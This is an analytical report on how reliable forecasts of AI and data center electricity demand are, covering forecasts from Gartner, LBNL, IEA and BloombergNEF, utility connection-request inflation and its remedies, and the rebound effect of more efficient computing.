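In 2024, Gartner predicted that AI servers would use 500 TWh in 2027. Its newer figure for AI servers is 175 TWh in 2026, so their electricity use would have to almost triple in a year to reach the forecast. Some reports concluded that demand had overtaken the forecast a year early, but they compared it with Gartner's figure of 565 TWh for 2026, which covers all data centers.

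AI servers will probably use less electricity in 2027 than forecast. The IEA estimates that the electricity use of AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. The same growth in 2027 would bring AI servers to about 260 TWh, giving the forecast a score of 1.9. Even if their use doubled that year, the score would be 1.4.

Most of the error in Gartner's 2024 forecast was already in its starting figure for 2023. Gartner estimated that AI servers used 195 TWh that year, which is more than it now estimates for 2026 and more than half of what all the world's data centers used in 2023. Kamiya and Coroamă couldn't assess the forecast because Gartner didn't disclose its method.

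They collected other forecasts of AI's electricity use from the same period, by the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the consultancy Deloitte, the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, IDC, and Schneider Electric, which published two. The table compares them with Gartner's 175 TWh. A tilde again marks a value interpolated between two published ones.

| Forecast | AI use in 2023 (TWh) | AI use in 2026 (TWh) | Score |
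|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | 12 | ~41 | 0.23 |
| Schneider Electric, 2023 | 39 | ~78–92 | 0.45–0.53 |
| IEA, 2024 | | 90 | 0.51 |
| Deloitte, 2024 | 45 | ~91 | 0.52 |
| IDC, 2024 | 33 | ~101 | 0.58 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2024 | 13 | ~134 | 0.77 |
| Schneider Electric, 2024 | | ~139–154 | 0.79–0.88 |
| de Vries, 2023, as a running total | 14–17 | 151–231 | 0.86–1.32 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2024 | 40 | ~296 | 1.7 |
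| Gartner, 2024 | 195 | ~395 | 2.3 |

Seven of the ten forecasts were too low, whereas the earlier forecasts by Mills, Andrae and Belkhir were too high. This result doesn't depend much on the exact estimate of actual use. If AI servers were really using only 130 TWh, five of the ten would still be well below it. Some of the forecasts may include cooling, in which case their figures for servers alone were even lower.

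In the 2023 column, the forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 16, or almost four without Gartner's, even though the year had just ended. None of the forecasters could look up the actual figure. De Vries-Gao notes that by 2024 Google had stopped publishing AI's share of its energy use and was calling the distinction between AI and other work "not meaningful".

De Vries-Gao's highest estimate now looks too high. TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity again in 2025, so he calculated that AI systems could be drawing 23 GW by the end of that year. Over a full year that is 201 TWh, or about 168 TWh without cooling. If he was right, use in 2026 should be well above 168 TWh, because companies have installed many more chips since, but Gartner's estimate for 2026 is only 175 TWh.

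Either Gartner's estimate is too low or the chips draw less power than he assumed. He assumed 65% of rated power, which is plausible for servers that train models, but LBNL currently assumes about 30% for servers doing inference. He also warned that low yields from a newer version of CoWoS might slow production.

### The same total from different inputs

In December 2024 LBNL projected that US data centers would use 325–580 TWh in 2028. Its June 2026 update projects 464 TWh for that year, close to the middle of the range. The estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, was at the low end of what LBNL had expected. Use would have to grow by 25% a year for four years to rise from that level to 464 TWh.

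Smith and colleagues changed most of the important assumptions about AI servers in the 18 months between the two reports, but the 2028 figure changed little.

| Input | What changed | Effect on projected use |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators shipped in 2030 | forecasts fell by as much as half | lower |
| Power per server | newer chips draw more | higher |
| Custom chips, such as Google's TPUs | LBNL counted them for the first time | higher |
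| All servers shipped in 2028 | forecast rose by 20% | higher |
| Time that inference servers spend working | from 40% to a level that reaches 20% only in 2030 | lower |
| Lifetime of AI servers | from 5.7 years to 5 | lower |

Forecasts of the number of chips fell, while the forecast of revenue from selling them rose substantially. Smith and colleagues conclude that the market is moving toward fewer chips that cost more and draw more power.

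Part of the fall is only a change of unit. Nobody knows what an accelerator will look like in 2030, so IDC's analysts count future high-end chips as multiples of a current one, Nvidia's B300, according to how much silicon they contain. Silicon supply currently limits production, so a manufacturer that puts twice as much silicon into each chip can make half as many. A forecast of chip numbers would then fall by half, though the chips together would need about the same electricity.

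A simplified example shows how the larger changes could cancel out. LBNL hasn't published such a breakdown, so the first two steps use invented round numbers. Start with AI servers that use 100 TWh:

1. Half as many chips would use 50 TWh.
2. If each chip draws twice the power, use returns to 100 TWh.
3. Suppose the servers handle inference and spend 20% of their time working instead of 40%. With LBNL's figures for working and idle power, their average draw falls from 40% of the rating to 30%, so use falls to 75 TWh.
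4. Custom chips made up 27% of accelerators shipped in 2024. Adding them at that share, with the same power per chip, brings use to 103 TWh.

The total ends up 3% higher, although every step changed it by at least a quarter.

Steps one and two cancel because the same silicon goes into fewer, larger chips, but steps three and four cancel by luck. LBNL lowered its assumption about inference because industry experts told it that operators need enough servers for the busiest hours. It added custom chips because its data supplier had started to cover them. Either change alone would have moved its projection for 2028 noticeably.

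The total's stability is therefore only weak evidence that LBNL got the total right in 2024. Better data on how busy inference servers are could change that assumption again, this time without an offsetting change elsewhere.

### 950 terawatt-hours and 194 gigawatts

The IEA has changed its projection for the world even less. In April 2025 it projected that data centers would use 945 TWh in 2030, and in 2026 it raised this to 950 TWh. Their electricity use grew 17% in 2025, as expected.

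Here too, opposing changes roughly balanced. Spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and developers announced many more projects. But shortages of power equipment and advanced chips got worse, and the IEA expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA concluded that very fast growth in the next few years had become less likely, but that use after 2030 could be higher than it had thought.

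BloombergNEF, an energy research company, has revised its forecast for US data centers much more. Its figures are for capacity in 2035:

| Published | Forecast for 2035 (GW) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 78 | |
| December 2025 | 106 | 36% |
| July 2026 | 194 | 83% |

The forecast rose about 2.5 times in 15 months, according to a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026).

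BloombergNEF introduced a new method in July, based on expected sales of AI chips, but it did not cause the jump, because the 194 GW figure doesn't include its results. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) presents them as a separate upper-bound scenario, with 207 GW going to the United States by 2033. That is 63 GW more than its main forecast for the same year.

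BloombergNEF attributes the increase in its July forecast mainly to developers announcing more projects. Its list of US projects grew by 101 GW between December and July. Early-stage projects also drove most of the December increase, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) reported that developers had announced about 140 new projects in a few months. BloombergNEF says shorter development times also affected its July forecast, but it doesn't say by how much.

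BloombergNEF had also underestimated US capacity, which passed 47 GW by the end of 2025, 16% more than it had forecast (Utility Dive, 2026). For Texas, it forecast 7.4 GW, and the estimated outcome was 8.9 GW. Dividing forecast by outcome gives scores of 0.86 for the US and 0.83 for Texas, so BloombergNEF had good reason to raise its figures. But raising the whole December forecast by 16% would give only 123 GW in 2035, which accounts for 17 of the additional 88 GW.

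Most of the rest depends on how many of the announced projects companies will build. The forecast rose by 88 GW while the project list grew by 101 GW. If new projects accounted for the whole increase, BloombergNEF would be expecting 87% of their capacity to be running by 2035. The actual share is lower because older projects and faster construction also raised the forecast, but the forecast still follows announcements closely.

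BloombergNEF uses developers' past completion rates to estimate how many projects will be finished. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, told Latitude Media that this could be "too generous" given the current obstacles to building. There is good reason to think so, since past completion rates come mostly from companies that had already built data centers, and companies that never have are behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects.

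The IEA and BloombergNEF contradict each other less than their revisions suggest. The IEA projects the world's energy use in 2030, while BloombergNEF projects US capacity in 2035, when today's shortages may be over. The difference in dates explains only part of the disagreement, because BloombergNEF also raised its US forecast for 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW. The IEA bases its projection mainly on equipment, so a shortage of chips or transformers limits that projection however many projects developers announce.

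BloombergNEF's revised forecast for 2030 also agrees with LBNL's. Both have data centers using about 12% of US electricity that year. So the July revision brought the 2030 forecast into line with an estimate based on chip shipments, while the 2035 forecast has no such support. (In November, BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) gave a world figure for 2035 of 2,354 TWh, almost four times current use.)

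### What the chips would cost

A forecast of AI's electricity use implies a level of spending on chips. In March 2025, Kamiya and Coroamă used this implied spending to test the highest projections for 2030.

Using 100 TWh in a year means drawing 11.4 GW on average. Nvidia's B200 chip is rated at 1 kilowatt, so it would take 11.4 million of them running at full power all year to use that much. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $340 billion.

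The largest investment plan at the time was a US target of $500 billion over five years. Kamiya and Coroamă assumed that all of it would go to chips and that the rest of the world would spend the same amount. That $1 trillion would buy enough chips to use about 300 TWh a year. They therefore considered 200–400 TWh likely for AI in 2030 and thought projections of 700–900 TWh were unrealistic, because they would require more than $2 trillion of chips.

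Spending has since grown much faster than that. The IEA expects the largest technology companies to increase their spending by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. That would bring their total for 2025 and 2026 to about $1.1 trillion, more than Kamiya and Coroamă allowed for the whole world by 2030. BloombergNEF found that spending by 14 large data center developers rose by two thirds in 2025 and expected a similar rise to follow.

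That money also pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, so the test needs new assumptions:

- **Spending** stays at $700 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. This leaves out smaller companies and most of China.
- **Half of it** buys accelerators. This is a guess, because the spending totals don't separate chips from everything else.
- **The price** stays at $30,000 for a chip rated at 1 kilowatt.
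- **Each chip** accounts for an average of 1 kilowatt, as in the original test.
- **Chips last five years**, as LBNL assumes, so the ones running in 2030 are those bought from 2026 on.

Companies would then buy $1.75 trillion worth of chips, or 58 million of them, and AI would use about 510 TWh in 2030.

The same assumptions can be checked against Gartner's figure of 175 TWh for 2026. Chips bought in 2025 would use 58 TWh, and those bought in 2026 about 51 TWh, since on average they run for half the year. The chips that de Vries-Gao counted for 2023 and 2024 would add 59 TWh, bringing the total to about 168 TWh. Half the spending was a guess, so some of the agreement is luck, but it suggests the guess isn't wildly wrong.

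The original test, which assumed 1 kilowatt per chip, did not give an upper limit. Kamiya and Coroamă called this assumption high because no chip runs at full power all year, but it also leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling. With de Vries-Gao's figures for those, and 65% of rated power, each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts. With LBNL's figures for a server doing inference, each chip accounts for about 0.6 kilowatts.

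| Chips in use | AI electricity use (TWh a year) |
|---|---|
| Original test: $1 trillion by 2030, all on chips | about 300 |
| Bought in 2025 and 2026 only, all spending on chips | 320 |
| Bought in 2025 and 2026 only, half on chips | 160 |
| Bought in 2026–2030, half on chips | 510 |
| The same, at 0.6 kW per chip | 310 |
| The same, at 1.4 kW per chip | 715 |
| The same, at 1 kW but $45,000 per chip | 340 |

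The range of 200–400 TWh was reasonable for the spending plans of early 2025, but now it looks low. At 1 kilowatt per chip, AI would use as little as 200 TWh in 2030 only if yearly spending on chips fell to less than a quarter of its 2026 level from 2027 on. That could happen, because the construction depends on investors staying confident. The IEA points out that technology companies can no longer pay for all of it from their own funds. But if spending just stayed at its 2026 level, AI would use more than 400 TWh in the central case.

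Higher chip prices could still keep AI's electricity use within the range. LBNL's data suppliers expect revenue to rise while the number of chips falls, which may mean buyers will pay more for each kilowatt of computing equipment. If the price rose by half, the same money would buy a third fewer chips and AI would use 340 TWh.

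## How reliable are power companies' forecasts of data center demand?

Utilities, the companies that supply electricity in an area, build power plants to match their own forecasts, so those forecasts have more direct consequences than a bank's or a consultancy's. They forecast load, the demand their customers place on the grid, as far as 25 or even 40 years ahead. They project ordinary demand from trends in population, business activity and weather. For data centers, they rely mostly on connection requests, developers' applications for grid capacity at particular sites. If a developer applies for 100 megawatts starting in 2030, the utility may add some or all of that to its 2030 forecast.

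Utilities often have to commit money and start building before they know which data centers will exist. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, a large gas-fired plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. A data center takes two to three years, according to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center.

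In much of the United States, one company owns the power plants and power lines and sells to every customer in its area. State regulators let it recover the cost of approved investments through its rates, plus a return for shareholders. If the expected data centers aren't built, the other customers pay for the unused plants. They may also pay if the data centers are built, because a data center lasts about 15 years and a gas plant lasts 30 to 40.

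### Five reactors

The best-known American example of this kind of error comes from the Pacific Northwest. Electricity demand there had grown by 7% a year for two decades, doubling every ten years. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters assumed this growth would continue and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, began building five nuclear reactors.

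The energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend, and the agency finished only one of the reactors. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, the largest public bond default in US history at the time. The bonds, which many people had bought for their retirement, lost nearly 90% of their value. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that some customers in the region still pay for the unfinished reactors in their monthly bills.

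Long construction times made the error expensive. If a utility expects demand to grow 7% a year and it grows 3%, the forecast for the tenth year will be 46% too high, and the utility will already have spent most of the construction money. Today's forecasts carry another risk because they depend on far fewer customers. A typical data center used to need 5 to 10 megawatts, but 200 is now common, so a single cancellation can undo several years of a small utility's expected growth.

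### Forecasts against generation

US utilities and grid operators file forecasts every year with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, on a form that also records how much electricity they generated. In a study funded by Nvidia, Koomey compared the forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid areas that together produce about three quarters of the country's electricity. Generation rose slowly from 2009 to 2023, and the forecasts filed since 2006 were mostly too high.

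Forecasts jumped in 2023. Across the whole sample, utilities expected generation to grow 26% by 2033, or about 2.4% a year. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, expected about 30% growth. Georgia Power expected 75%, or nearly 6% a year.

So far, the national figure looks reasonable. US electricity use fell in 2023, but by 2026 it was more than 4% higher than in November 2022. Nearly all of that growth came in 2024 and 2025, at about 2% a year. LBNL's estimates imply that data centers added about 66 TWh over those two years, roughly two fifths of the national increase. But two years is too short to test the forecasts, because many of the data centers they include would open later in the decade.

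The older record is also weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. Most of those forecasts covered years when US demand was flat, and a forecast of growth is always too high when demand stays flat. LBNL's 2016 projection was too low once growth returned. *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, a 2026 study by Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues, shows that Georgia Power's accuracy also varied by period. The utility's peak demand forecasts from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high, but those from 2017 until the 2023 jump were close to actual demand.

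### 100,000 simulations of the Southeast

The same study tested the current forecasts of six utilities in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas. From the utilities' filings and public statements, it estimated that they expected data centers to need 14.3 GW by 2031, up from 4.3 GW in 2025. It then ran 100,000 simulations:

1. Each one started at 4.3 GW.
2. It drew a growth rate at random from 15 published forecasts for the United States or the world, ranging from 7% to 27% a year.
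3. It drew a second, slower rate for the years after 2030.

Three quarters of the simulations put demand in 2031 between 6.7 and 11 GW, and only 218 exceeded the utilities' forecast of 14.3 GW. Manickaraj and colleagues concluded that the forecast had about a 1-in-500 chance of coming true. In a second set of simulations, which assumed larger gains in efficiency, only 13 exceeded the forecast.

The 1-in-500 figure depends heavily on when growth slows. The published percentiles are consistent with only four years of fast growth after 2025. For example, the 97.5th percentile for 2029 is 11.2 GW, which is what 4.3 GW becomes after growing 27% a year for four years. After 2029, that percentile rises much more slowly. With a fifth year of fast growth, every simulation that drew the 27% rate would pass 14.3 GW by 2031. If all 15 rates are equally likely, that would be 1 in 15 simulations.

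The required growth rate also depends on the starting level. Utility filings suggest that data centers in the region already needed between 5.1 and 6.7 GW. Starting from 4.3 GW, adding 10 GW in six years requires growth of 22% a year, which only two of the 15 forecasts reach. Starting from 6.7 GW, it requires 16% a year, close to the IEA's base case for the world.

Manickaraj and colleagues also assume that the Southeast will grow at the national or global rate. But the region's share of US growth was rising in 2024 and 2025, according to Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a forecast that the consultancy DNV made with the Texas grid operator. The utilities' forecast is therefore at the high end of what outside analysts expect, but its chance of coming true is much higher than 1 in 500. Georgia's regulators evidently found it plausible, since in December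 2025 they approved about 10 GW of new generating capacity for Georgia Power alone, mainly to supply data centers.

### One request, counted several times

Connection requests overstate future demand for several reasons, and the errors multiply. Suppose a developer wants to build one data center with a 1,000-megawatt connection.

**Filing.** The developer doesn't yet know which utility can connect it soonest, so it applies to three. Applying costs little, and each utility records the same 1,000 megawatts. London Economics International quotes a former Texas utility commissioner as saying that as long as a place in the queue costs less than its expected value, "you'll buy queue positions all day long." A PJM manager has said publicly that companies pitch the same data centers in different locations, and PJM had no way to check for duplicates across its utilities.

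Some applicants for grid connections are speculators who have no tenant or financing and hope to sell the site once it has a connection. Meta's former energy strategy director said that even technology companies receive the same project from several bidders. A former Google executive estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centers under construction.

A data center developer signs a supply contract only after the utility has told it what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. Before signing, the developer can withdraw at little cost. The potential large customers on Georgia Power's list would need more than 68 GW in 2032, about four times its system's record demand. According to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, more than 60 GW of that is in early review with no binding commitment.

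**Construction.** The chosen site will probably open late. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, found that large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average. Delays may be getting longer. A May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, cited by RMI, found that construction had not started on more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled workers and equipment, and local opposition.

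Once open, a data center won't use all the power its grid connection allows. Rosenberg and colleagues studied metered data from 54 sites in Texas. At sites with several years of data, the highest demand leveled off after about two years at 40–50% of the approved capacity. On an average day, demand peaked at 20% of that capacity in the first years and 30% later.

In this example, requests for 3,000 megawatts lead to one data center that draws at most 400 to 500 megawatts. But the metered sites may not represent the next generation of data centers. Only six were hyperscale AI sites, while 13 were cryptocurrency mines. Companies that have paid for scarce AI chips also have a strong reason to keep them running.

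### What 28% means

In August 2026 Techstrong IT reported an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that utilities and grid operators would commit to supplying about 298 GW, or 28%, of the 1,066 GW that US data center developers had requested. The full 1,066 GW equals 83% of the capacity of all large US power plants.

The 28% estimate seems to describe how much power utilities have agreed to supply, though many people took it to mean that 28% of the data centers would be built. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) put utilities' high-confidence commitments at 303 GW early in the year, which is also 28% of 1,066 GW. Developers may still cancel, build late or use less than they asked for. Even 28% of the total, or 298 GW, is 44% more than the 207 GW in BloombergNEF's upper-bound scenario for US data centers in 2033. In March the utilities' trade association counted at least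 39 GW of data centers, factories and other large customers that its members were preparing to connect, according to Construction Owners' *Utilities Prepare for 39 GW Data Center Load* (2026).

The other 72% probably includes both imaginary projects and real ones that can't get the power they need, but the total doesn't show how much of each. CoStar News' *Power system development seen lagging far behind data center project demand* (2026) presents the same research as evidence of a shortage, with permits and equipment holding back power for real projects.

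The forecasts are much lower than the requests because utilities leave out or discount many projects. London Economics added up mid-2025 forecasts from regions with 77% of the country's electricity use, taking the low case wherever there was a choice. The total was 65 GW of data center demand in 2030, or about 84 GW when scaled up to the whole country. LBNL's 2026 projection, which starts from equipment shipments, implies an average draw of 74 GW in 2030, and peak demand would be somewhat higher. The utilities' national total in mid-2025 was therefore not obviously inflated, though individual utilities' forecasts could still be badly wrong.

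Forecasts have risen since then. RMI reports that utilities now expect peak demand from all customers to grow by 166 GW by 2030. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that the data center part of that forecast may be 25 GW too high.

### Enough chips?

London Economics compared the forecasts with the supply of chips and reached a harsher conclusion, that developers were requesting more capacity than they planned to build. It calculated that each new AI chip, with its share of other equipment and cooling, would add 1.5 to 1.75 kilowatts of demand. At that rate, the world's chip output from 2025 to 2030 would support 63 GW of new data centers. The US forecasts it had collected called for 57 GW, or 90% of that, although the United States buys less than half of the world's chips.

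Comparing the forecasts with chip supply is a good idea, but London Economics' estimate of that supply was far too low. It started from 3.85 million data center GPUs in 2023 and assumed that output would grow by an average of 10.7% a year, a rate taken from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, most of which doesn't make AI chips. Its method gives 4.6 million chips worldwide in 2024, while the market data that LBNL uses shows 5.1 million GPUs shipped to the United States alone. If output grew by 30% a year from 2024, the same calculation would give about 126 GW, and meeting the US forecasts would take only 45% of it. The comparison therefore no longer shows that the 2025 forecasts were impossible.

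### Who gains from a high forecast

Developers gain from filing extra requests because each one costs little and keeps a possible site open. Utilities also gain from believing these requests, because a regulated utility earns its return on the money it has invested, so a forecast that justifies new plants raises its future profit. Argus Media reports that Duke Energy has raised its spending plan to $103 billion and that Oncor, a Texas utility, has raised its plan to a record $47.5 billion. The head of NextEra Energy, a large power producer, said in 2025 that a new gas plant would cost $2,400 per kilowatt, three times what his company paid in 2022. At that price, each unneeded gigawatt costs $2.4 billion.

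Utilities also face some pressure not to overestimate demand. Regulators can refuse to let a utility charge customers for an investment that was imprudent when it was made, though a utility with many connection requests can usually defend its decision. Large customers also object to inflated forecasts. In 2024, Microsoft asked Georgia's regulators to base near-term decisions on mature projects with firm commitments, because overestimates could lead Georgia Power to buy too much carbon-intensive generation. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026) objects because the association's members would help pay for equipment left unused if the demand didn't appear.

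The critics have interests too. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned its study while utilities in the region were planning new gas plants and pipelines, and Nvidia benefits if people worry less about AI's electricity use. These interests are a reason to check the inputs on both sides, though they don't show whose numbers are right.

### The case for building early

Utilities have a good reason to err on the high side when they forecast demand, since a shortage can do more harm than a surplus. Spare capacity raises everyone's bills, but a blackout can stop hospitals, factories and water pumps all at once. In August 2020 a heat wave pushed California's demand above what planners had prepared for. This and other problems led grid operators to order power cuts on two days, and nearly half a million people lost electricity.

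This argument justifies a safety margin, but it applies less to data centers than to homes. A utility can tell a developer to wait for a connection until a new plant is ready, but it can't tell a city to stop using air conditioning in the meantime. If a utility underestimates data center demand, the project is usually delayed and perhaps lost to another state. If the utility connects the data centers anyway, it risks blackouts.

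Demand has grown fast in some regions. Data center capacity in Texas rose from 5.8 to 9.0 GW in the year to July 2025, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. In the summer of 2026, the state's average weekly peaks stayed above a 2023 record for six weeks (DiGangi, 2026, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*). In Virginia, the research group 451 Research expected data center demand to rise by 28% in 2026, to 16.6 GW (S&P Global, 2026). Bank of America's analysts expect data center demand nationwide to outpace utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*).

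Clear cases of power companies forecasting too little demand are harder to find than cases of them forecasting too much. Fast growth isn't enough to establish that a forecast was too low, because planners may have expected it. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, has tracked data centers for over a decade and forecast in 2023 that peak demand in its area would grow by more than 50% in ten years. In Ireland, data centers account for 21% of electricity use, but we can't tell from that share whether planners expected it. One of the better-documented underestimates, BloombergNEF's estimate of Texas capacity in 2025, was 17% too low, but it came from an outside analyst.

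### Deposits, discounts and back-tests

The simplest remedy is to charge for requests. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved new terms for data centers that connect to AEP Ohio's grid. Developers must pay nonrefundable fees for studies, show that they can finance the project, and pay a fee if they break the contract. The queue of requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, and developers signed contracts for 5.6 GW, on top of the 12.2 GW already under contract. AEP Ohio's forecast of total demand in 2030 fell by about a third.

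Some contracts also require customers to pay for a minimum share of the capacity they reserve, which London Economics found to range from 50% to 85%. If data centers use as little of their connections as those in Texas, this percentage strongly affects what they pay for exaggerating their needs. A customer that peaks at half of its reserved capacity pays almost nothing for exaggerating under a 50% minimum, but pays for a large amount of unused capacity under an 85% minimum.

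Other utilities and grid operators discount the requests they receive. PJM now counts a project due within three years only if it has a firm commitment, such as a supply contract or construction under way. It gives later projects less weight unless they have reached milestones such as control of the site. ERCOT compared past requests with what happened and found that, besides the 220-day delay, data centers had reached only about half of their requested load. In its 2025 forecast, it therefore moved contracted projects back by 180 days and cut requested load by half.

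| Where | Remedy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | fees, proof of finance, exit charges | queue down from 30 GW to 13 GW; forecast for 2030 down by a third |
| Indiana Michigan Power | long-term financial commitments | forecast for 2030 down by about half |
| Exelon, a utility group in the eastern US | priority for likelier projects | queue down by nearly 40%, to 11 GW |
| ERCOT | discounts based on back-testing | 37% of requested load counted in the forecast for 2030 |

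Nobody will know whether the lower forecasts are more accurate until about 2030. The Ohio result is good evidence that many requests weren't serious, because the developers left when they had to risk money. But some may have moved to a state with easier terms, which would make Ohio's forecast more accurate without reducing the national total. Wood Mackenzie's *US utility large-load pipelines* reports that new requests across the country are arriving faster than old ones advance or drop out. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (November 2026), which reviewed 17 markets, found that most of the reforms were too new to judge and that the evidence was strongest for financial commitments.

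ERCOT based its discount on projects that were built, so it corrects for late opening and low use but not for projects that never open. ERCOT applied the discount to requests with start dates as late as 2032, many of which lacked enough information to confirm that the project exists. The resulting forecast, published in April 2025, was 37.9 GW of data center demand in 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues instead started from a commercial database of announced projects and checked a sample against permits, satellite images and news reports. Their base case has 42 GW of data center capacity in Texas in 2030. If the sites used 40–50% of that capacity, their separate peaks would add up to 17–21 GW, about half of ERCOT's figure. Demand at the grid's busiest hour would be lower still, because the sites don't all peak together and some can cut their use. In the base case, it is 14.1 GW in 2035. S&P Global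 (2026) projects about 8 GW for 2030. Some of the gap between 8 and 37.9 GW exists because the forecasts measure different things, but a planner who used the wrong one could still build several times more than needed.

ERCOT's forecasts have kept growing despite the discounts. In July 2026 it projected that total demand would double by 2032 (Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). By August it was tracking 474 GW of connection requests, more than five times its record demand. On August 3 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused all new data center connections until the state had audited them. BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of demand (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, and officials said the pause could affect its next long-term forecast (Walton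 (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

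## Does more efficient computing lower energy use?

More efficient chips and AI models could reduce the electricity that data centers need. They could also make computing so cheap that people use far more of it. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that is lost to this extra use. If an improvement should save 100 kilowatt-hours but saves only 70, the rebound is 30%.

A direct rebound is extra use of the same service, as when a company runs more AI queries because each one costs less. An indirect rebound happens when people spend the money they save on something else that uses energy. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) gives the example of drivers who spend their fuel savings on flights. If the rebound is larger than 100% of the expected energy savings, total energy use rises. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox.

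The second name comes from William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who published *The Coal Question* in 1865. Jevons argued that Britain was burning more coal than ever because steam engines had become much more efficient, which made steam power cheap enough for new uses. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) reprints the passage in which he called it "a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically meant using less of it. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), the economists Khazzoom and Brookes revived the argument in the 1980s and, like Jevons, thought backfire was inevitable. Others have denied that backfire happens at all.

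### The condition for backfire

Whether an efficiency gain backfires depends on how much it lowers the price of computing and how strongly buyers respond. Suppose that energy makes up a share *s* of the cost of computing. Suppose also that demand has a price elasticity of *e*, meaning that buyers use *e*% more computing when its price falls by 1%. If computing efficiency then rises by 1%:

1. The same amount of computing needs about 1% less energy.
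2. The cost of computing falls by *s*%, because only the energy part of the cost has shrunk.
3. If sellers pass the saving on, buyers use *e* × *s*% more computing.
4. Energy use changes by the sum of the two effects:

**Change in energy use ≈ (e × s − 1)%**

The rebound is *e* × *s*, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand for computing and *s* is energy's share of the cost of computing. An efficiency gain raises energy use only if the rebound is greater than 1. If *s* = 0.1 and *e* = 2, which is a strong response to price, a 1% gain in efficiency changes energy use by 0.2 − 1 = −0.8%, so four fifths of the saving remains. At that value of *s*, energy use would rise only if the elasticity were above 10.

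Now suppose that the same technical progress lowers the total cost of computing, including the chips and the building, by 1%. Buyers use *e*% more computing, but each unit needs 1% less energy, so energy use changes by about (*e* − 1)%. If *e* = 2, energy use rises by 1%, and any elasticity above 1 causes backfire.

The approximation works only for small changes. The table gives exact results for larger ones, assuming the elasticity stays at 2 and energy starts at a tenth of the cost.

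| Improvement | Price of computing | Amount of computing | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency doubles, other costs stay the same | down 5% | up 11% | down 45% |
| Energy efficiency rises tenfold, other costs stay the same | down 9% | up 21% | down 88% |
| Energy and all other costs per computation halve | down 50% | 4 times | 2 times |

For AI, a rough calculation supports an *s* of about 0.1. An Nvidia B200 chip that draws 1 kilowatt continuously for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $3,500, compared with about $30,000 for the chip. Electricity is therefore about a tenth of the combined cost, and a smaller share once the building and the rest of the server are included.

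The elasticity is harder to estimate. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data on language model use to estimate a short-run elasticity just above 1. At that value, the rebound would be about 10% if only energy got cheaper and slightly over 100% if the whole cost of computing fell. A short-run estimate leaves out uses that take longer to develop.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) assumes a lower central value, 0.7, in a model of US electricity demand, based partly on studies of internet services. At 0.7, even an improvement that halved the whole cost of computing would reduce energy use by 19%. In the model, demand for AI grows mainly because incomes grow.

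But one of Kim and colleagues' scenarios suggests their model leaves something out. When efficiency doubles every 2.34 years, AI's electricity use falls so low that they call the result implausible. They also cite evidence that the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years, yet AI's electricity use has soared. Either buyers respond to price more than the model assumes, or demand is growing for other reasons, such as better AI models.

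### Cheaper energy or cheaper computing

The two versions of the calculation explain much of the dispute over AI and the Jevons paradox. Koomey rejects the claim that efficiency gains in computing always raise energy use by more than they save. He argues that energy is only one of the costs of computing, and that a new technology also replaces older ones that used energy. He accepts that people use more computing when technical progress makes it cheaper, but he doesn't think energy efficiency is the main reason.

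Luccioni and colleagues argue that a more efficient AI model doesn't necessarily reduce AI's total use of resources and that an increase is "highly plausible". Their argument is compatible with Koomey's claim because he is mostly describing what happens when only energy gets cheaper, while they consider AI as a whole getting cheaper. Koomey and Luccioni's group both want technology companies to publish more data.

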